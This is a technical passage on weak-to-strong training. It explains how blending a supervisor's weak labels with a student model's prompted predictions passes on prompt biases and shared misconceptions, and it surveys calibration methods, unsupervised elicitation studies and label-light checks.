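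A less flexible error model does better in this case. Suppose it uses the same rates for all questions, and the other questions lead it to estimate a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The posterior for a weak "false" is then 0.68, and the group's average falls to 0.71. If the student learns this average, recomputing the posteriors with 0.71 as the prior lowers the average to 0.29, so the weak labels correct the student by the second round.

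But fixed rates do just as much harm when the supervisor is wrong. If the true answer to all 100 questions were "true", the student would be right and the supervisor wrong on 90 of them, and the same calculation would lower the student from 0.95 to 0.29. The prompted predictions and weak labels are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only these can determine which model is wrong.

The features in EM Posterior don't resolve the ambiguity either. The method treats log-odds that barely change between templates as a sign that the student is reliable, but a model's log-odds can be just as stable for a misconception as for a fact. Lu's tests suggest that classifiers trained on a model's activations may have a similar problem, since they often tracked the model's belief instead of the truth.

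Outside evidence about the supervisor would help. Raykar and colleagues let the user put a prior on each labeller's error rates, so that the estimates don't move too far without strong evidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained fit, and an extension lets them vary between regions of the data. Such limits help only if they hold for the group in question. About ten true labels from the group would usually show which model was wrong, but someone would first have to suspect a problem there, and the student's confident, consistent answers in that group give little reason to.

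## Prompt bias and how a blend passes it on

Some of the student's confident errors come from the prompt. A prompted prediction depends on what the model knows about an example and on how the prompt presents the question, and a blend copies both influences into the training target. The prompt can bias the model toward one answer word, such as "yes" over "no", or toward whichever option comes first. The model's answer may change with the wording or the worked examples. It may also answer a different question from the one we meant, which is the hardest of these faults to detect and correct.

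### Answer words, positions and wording

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced much of GPT-3's unreliability to biases of this kind. When GPT-3 classified texts spread evenly over 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict label words that are common on the web.

Newer models also favour particular words, but the favoured words vary by model. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards answering "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly prefer "yes" and others "no", so a correction measured on one model may be wrong for another.

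A model's preference for a word is easy to confuse with a preference for where an answer appears in the prompt, because "yes" usually comes before "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated both preferences from the model's actual verdict in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The bias was widespread but took a different form in each model, and the largest apparent biases were almost unrelated to the verdict.

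Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position alone. They put the correct option of every multiple-choice question at A, then at B, C and D. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, on a broad set of English exam questions:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Told to think step by step |
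|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no gap in its thinking mode, which reasons at length. But we usually read a prompted prediction from a single token, before the model has reasoned. The bias can also return in other languages, as with GPT-5.2, which had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when told to think step by step.

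Comparisons between two replies have the same problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges, giving them each pair of replies in both orders. An unbiased judge would favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points, and Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2.

The worked examples in a prompt can also bias a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues gave a small GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews, and in one case changing only their order raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

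*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Given four judged examples, the model judged whether each of 200 answers to questions about videos matched the reference answer. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% when its examples were balanced and 58% when three of the four were rejections, but 86% when three of the four were acceptances. The study used only one set of examples skewed in each direction, so it's uncertain whether skew towards rejection is harmless. In weak-to-strong training, a supervisor that labels too many examples "true" would produce a skewed few-shot prompt, and p would then have some of the same bias.

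A prompt's wording can affect a model's labels even when the prompt contains no examples. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the prompt with the same meaning changed 11% to 16% of its labels. The best wording is hard to predict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompt features such as length, choice of verb and the role assigned to the model. None of them explained, beyond chance, how well different models agreed with one another.

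### How the tilt reaches the target

Suppose the true answer is "false", the weak label is w = 0.4 and the prompted prediction is p = 0.7. An equal blend of the two is 0.55, which turns a correct label into an incorrect one.

Suppose the prompt adds 1.39 to the log-odds of "true" on every question, which multiplies the odds by four. A probability of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting the 1.39 leaves −0.54, a probability of 0.37. The blend is then 0.38, so the label doesn't change.

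When the weak label w is 0.4 and has the same weight as the strong model's prediction p, the target favours "true" whenever p is above 0.6. The prompt's tilt lifts every prediction between 0.27 and 0.6 past that point, so on those questions the tilt changes which answer the target favours. The product blend is affected more because it adds the log-odds, which passes on the whole tilt. For example, if the tilt raises a prediction from about 0.37 to 0.70, the product blend gives 0.61 instead of 0.28.

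Training on more examples doesn't average away a constant error like prompt bias, and a classifier can easily learn it. Self-training can then entrench it. A posterior label also carries the error, because it uses the biased prediction as its prior.

### Subtracting a constant tilt

Zhao and colleagues estimated the prompt's bias by keeping the prompt and its examples but replacing the text to classify with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each answer's probability on real inputs by its probability on "N/A". For two answers, this amounts to subtracting the log-odds on "N/A" from the log-odds on the real input. If the student gives "true" a probability of 0.8 on "N/A", we subtract 1.39 from the log-odds of every prediction, which is the correction the worked example needs.

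Such content-free calibration can remove a preference for a label word and the pull of the worked examples, because both also affect the answer to "N/A". It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. (This meaning of calibration differs from the one used earlier.)

The method fails when "N/A" is not content-free. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, which leads the model to predict that the sentence answers the question. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the dataset, but these can also suggest an answer by chance.

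Zhou and colleagues' own method uses no artificial input. It averages the model's score for each class over a batch of real, unlabelled examples and subtracts that average. They compared the methods on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with one worked example per class in the prompt. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Correction | Film review sentiment | QNLI | Average of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
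| None | 93.6 | 81.2 | 66.2 |
| "N/A" | 95.5 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Random words from the dataset | 94.3 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| Batch average | 95.4 | 82.5 | 74.4 |

About ten unlabelled examples were enough for the batch average to work well. The average also recovered much of the accuracy lost when the researchers used pairs of emoji as label words.

A constant correction can't remove a bias that varies between examples. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts did. In 11 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the model reported a fault in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of cases. The "N/A" correction reduced the 11 to 10, and the batch average raised it to 12.

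Subtracting the average doesn't guarantee balanced answers. If nine predictions are 0.95 and one is 0.05, the average is 0.86, and nine of the ten are still above it. Patel and colleagues removed the imbalance in all eight combinations where they showed the model three similar logs with their true labels, but weak-to-strong training can't use this fix because it has no true labels.

### Swapping and rewording

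As in EM Posterior, swapping the order of two replies and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for a position. Suppose the evidence favors reply A by 0.4 in log-odds and the model adds 1 for whichever reply comes first. The log-odds for A are 1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, which average to 0.4. For a true-or-false question, we can swap the order in which the prompt lists the two answers. Neither swap removes a preference for the word "true" itself.

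Asking about a claim and its negation does remove it. If s is the model's untilted log-odds that the claim is true and c is its preference for the word "true", it should give

claim: s + c
negation: −s + c

Half the difference is s and half the sum is c. In the worked example, the model would give the claim a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.87, although the two can't both be likely. The calculation recovers s = −0.54 and c = 1.39. The method assumes that the model handles negation properly and that its preference for "true" is the same for both sentences.

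Averaging over templates reduces the effect of any one wording, but it doesn't remove a bias that the wordings share. Three templates with tilts of 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4 have an average tilt of 1.4. If all three measure popularity when we want to measure truth, averaging them gives a more precise measure of popularity.

### When the classes are unbalanced

We can also remove a tilt by choosing what share of answers should be "true". *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) reweights the answers until the average prediction for each class matches a chosen share. With two classes, this adds the same constant to every example's log-odds. The method did about as well as choosing the best threshold from true labels, without using any labels itself. The median threshold of Burns and colleagues also removes a constant tilt from hardened predictions, because adding a constant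 doesn't change how the examples rank.

This requires the right share of "true" answers. Suppose only ten of 100 questions have the answer "true", and a student with no prompt bias gives "true" a probability of 0.9 on those ten and 0.1 on the other 90. Its average is 0.18. Forcing that average up to 0.5 means adding 1.98 to every log-odds, a larger shift than in the worked example, and raises the 90 correct predictions of 0.1 to about 0.45.

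They can then no longer correct the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the weak label on one of these questions is wrongly 0.6. An equal blend with the original prediction gives 0.35, which corrects the answer, but an equal blend with the "corrected" prediction gives 0.52, which is still above 0.5 and therefore wrong.

*Beyond Prompting* (2022) makes the same criticism of calibration by average predictions. The correction penalizes any class the model predicts often, whether the model is biased toward it or the class really is common. The paper argues that one such method improved results because the test datasets happened to be balanced.

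Estimating the share from the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues recommend, helps only if we allow for the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor labels 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones "true". If 10% of the answers are true, it labels 35% of the questions "true". Writing m for that share, and a and b again for the supervisor's true-positive and false-positive rates, we can recover the real share of true answers:

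π = (m − b) / (a − b)

This gives (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.50, or 10%. Estimating b as 0.25 instead would give 18%. *OTTER* (2024) uses a related method, which measures a classifier's errors on labelled data from another source. The method assumes that only the class shares differ between the two datasets, and *OTTER* warns that the resulting estimate can be heavily biased.

### Answering a different question

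None of these corrections helps much when the model judges the wrong thing. Suppose we ask whether political statements are true, and the model adds 1.39 to the log-odds for left-wing statements and subtracts 1.39 for right-wing ones. If both kinds are equally common, these shifts average to zero. The answer to "N/A" looks neutral, about the right number of answers are "true", and swapping the answer words changes nothing. But a false left-wing statement that should get 0.37 still gets 0.70, and an equal blend again overturns a correct weak label of 0.4.

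The weak label provides some protection, because the supervisor learned from labels for the intended task. At α = 1 the blend no longer includes the weak label, so the student can learn only the model's own concept of the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods without external labels as a search for answers that are jointly likely under the model, with the pretrained model as the prior. Such a search can make the model's answers more consistent with its own concept of the task, but it uses no other information about which task we intended.

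Wen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, show how far the model's own concept can go. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, and ask the model to label it with all the current labels in its prompt.
3. Fix contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both being "true".
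4. Keep the change if it makes the labels easier to predict from one another and more consistent. Otherwise keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

After fine-tuning on these labels, Llama models judged mathematics solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on true labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On chat replies, the method reached 68.0%, while training on crowdworkers' labels gave 65.5%. In guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the method and training on true labels both reached about 80%, while people were right 60% of the time.

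Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant this way. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

The consistency rules were essential on chat replies. Without them, the algorithm almost always gave every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable. On the misconceptions dataset, the rules may have helped too much. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the rules there relied on knowing which answers have the same true label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal the labels of several others.

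Shrivastava and colleagues used a simpler method on the same chat and mathematics tasks. They fine-tuned on zero-shot predictions after removing contradictions, and nearly matched training on a small set of true labels. They had trouble reproducing the original algorithm, whose labels on chat replies reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46%. They also found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy, so formatting caused some of the poor zero-shot results.

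With larger training sets, some of their simple methods fell to about 50–55% accuracy within two epochs when the model relabelled its data during training. Keeping the labels fixed prevented this, which is a reason to use a frozen p rather than the student's current predictions.

Wen and colleagues showed the limits of their method with a task it could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not include mentioning the sun.

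A blend would do harm here. Suppose a supervisor had learned this preference well enough to be right on 70% of pairs, while the student's confident judgements of quality were right on 50%, independently. They would disagree on half of the pairs, and the supervisor would be right in 70% of those disagreements, so replacing its label with the student's answer would usually make a right label wrong.

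### Features more salient than truth

A preference for the sun is arbitrary, but more realistic tasks can also lead a model to the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested prompting and several classifiers trained on Llama models' activations. One of the classifiers, contrast-consistent search, learns without labels to give a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores.

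In one test, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt included a sentence saying that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

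Even when the prompt clearly asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The exception was a group of classifiers based on the main directions in which activations vary. But this group made a similar error on online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness and most methods labelled toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

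Unbalanced training data also caused problems. The researchers trained the methods to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, using sets in which 99% or 100% were safe. The only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a classifier trained on true labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, however, two unsupervised classifiers did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right.

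The third challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but every method was about as confident on them as on mathematics, or more so. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method that repeatedly put its own answers back into the prompt came to mark every politically liberal answer as correct. In a blend, confident predictions like these would override the supervisor's labels on questions where the model has no knowledge to add.

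Canavan and colleagues hoped that some supervision would steer the unsupervised methods towards the right concept. They trained a classifier on a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss and an ordinary loss on the easy number comparisons. They also combined many classifiers, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy task. Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither reliably solved any of the three problems.

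This is the closest test of whether supervision can correct a model's choice of concept, but the supervision was correct and came from another task. The weak labels in a blend contain mistakes but come from the task itself, so they might do more to identify the intended concept. Canavan and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

### Checks that need few or no true labels

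Counting how often the model answers "true" is very easy, but a single overall rate can be misleading. In Patel and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a fault in 52% of the logs, close to the true 50%, but its rate was 92% on one of the four datasets and 11% on another. Checking the rate for each type of question would catch this, if we know roughly what the rates should be. It would miss wrong answers that cancel out within a type.

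Swapping the options, negating the claim or rewording the prompt can also test for prompt bias without labels. If the answers change, the prompt is affecting them, but if they stay the same, the model may still be consistently answering the wrong question.

When we suspect a particular distraction, we can add it at random, as Canavan and colleagues did with the professor's opinion, and measure how much p changes. Since chance decides which answer gets the endorsement, any average shift must come from the endorsement. For a feature that is already in the data, such as political leaning, we can prompt the model about it directly and check whether its answers to the two questions are suspiciously similar. Similar answers don't prove there is a fault, because the feature may be related to the truth. Both tests only work for distractions we already suspect.

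We can test whether a student trained on the blend still learns something new from the weak labels by planting an arbitrary preference, such as preferring poems about the sun. We label examples with this rule, add mistakes to the labels, and train students with different values of α. The rule provides the true answers, so no human labels are needed. If the student learns the rule at α = 0 but falls to chance as α rises, its own predictions are overriding the weak labels. This test covers a concept unlike any the model would apply by default. In practice the intended concept may be close to the model's default, and the student may then get most cases right but fail on the few where the two differ.

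A small number of true labels is most useful for checking cases where the blend's label differs from the supervisor's. If we check 50 such cases at random and the blend is right in 35, its accuracy on them is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so overruling the supervisor probably does more good than harm overall. The blend could still be wrong on nearly every question of a particular type.

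The sample also misses mistakes that the two models share, because the blend doesn't change those labels. Finding them requires a second sample, drawn from the questions on which the models agree. In the earlier example with fully shared errors, about 11 of 50 such answers would be wrong, compared with about 5 if the errors were independent. Both samples require a checker who can tell which answers are right, since one with the same misconception as the models would mark their shared mistakes as correct.
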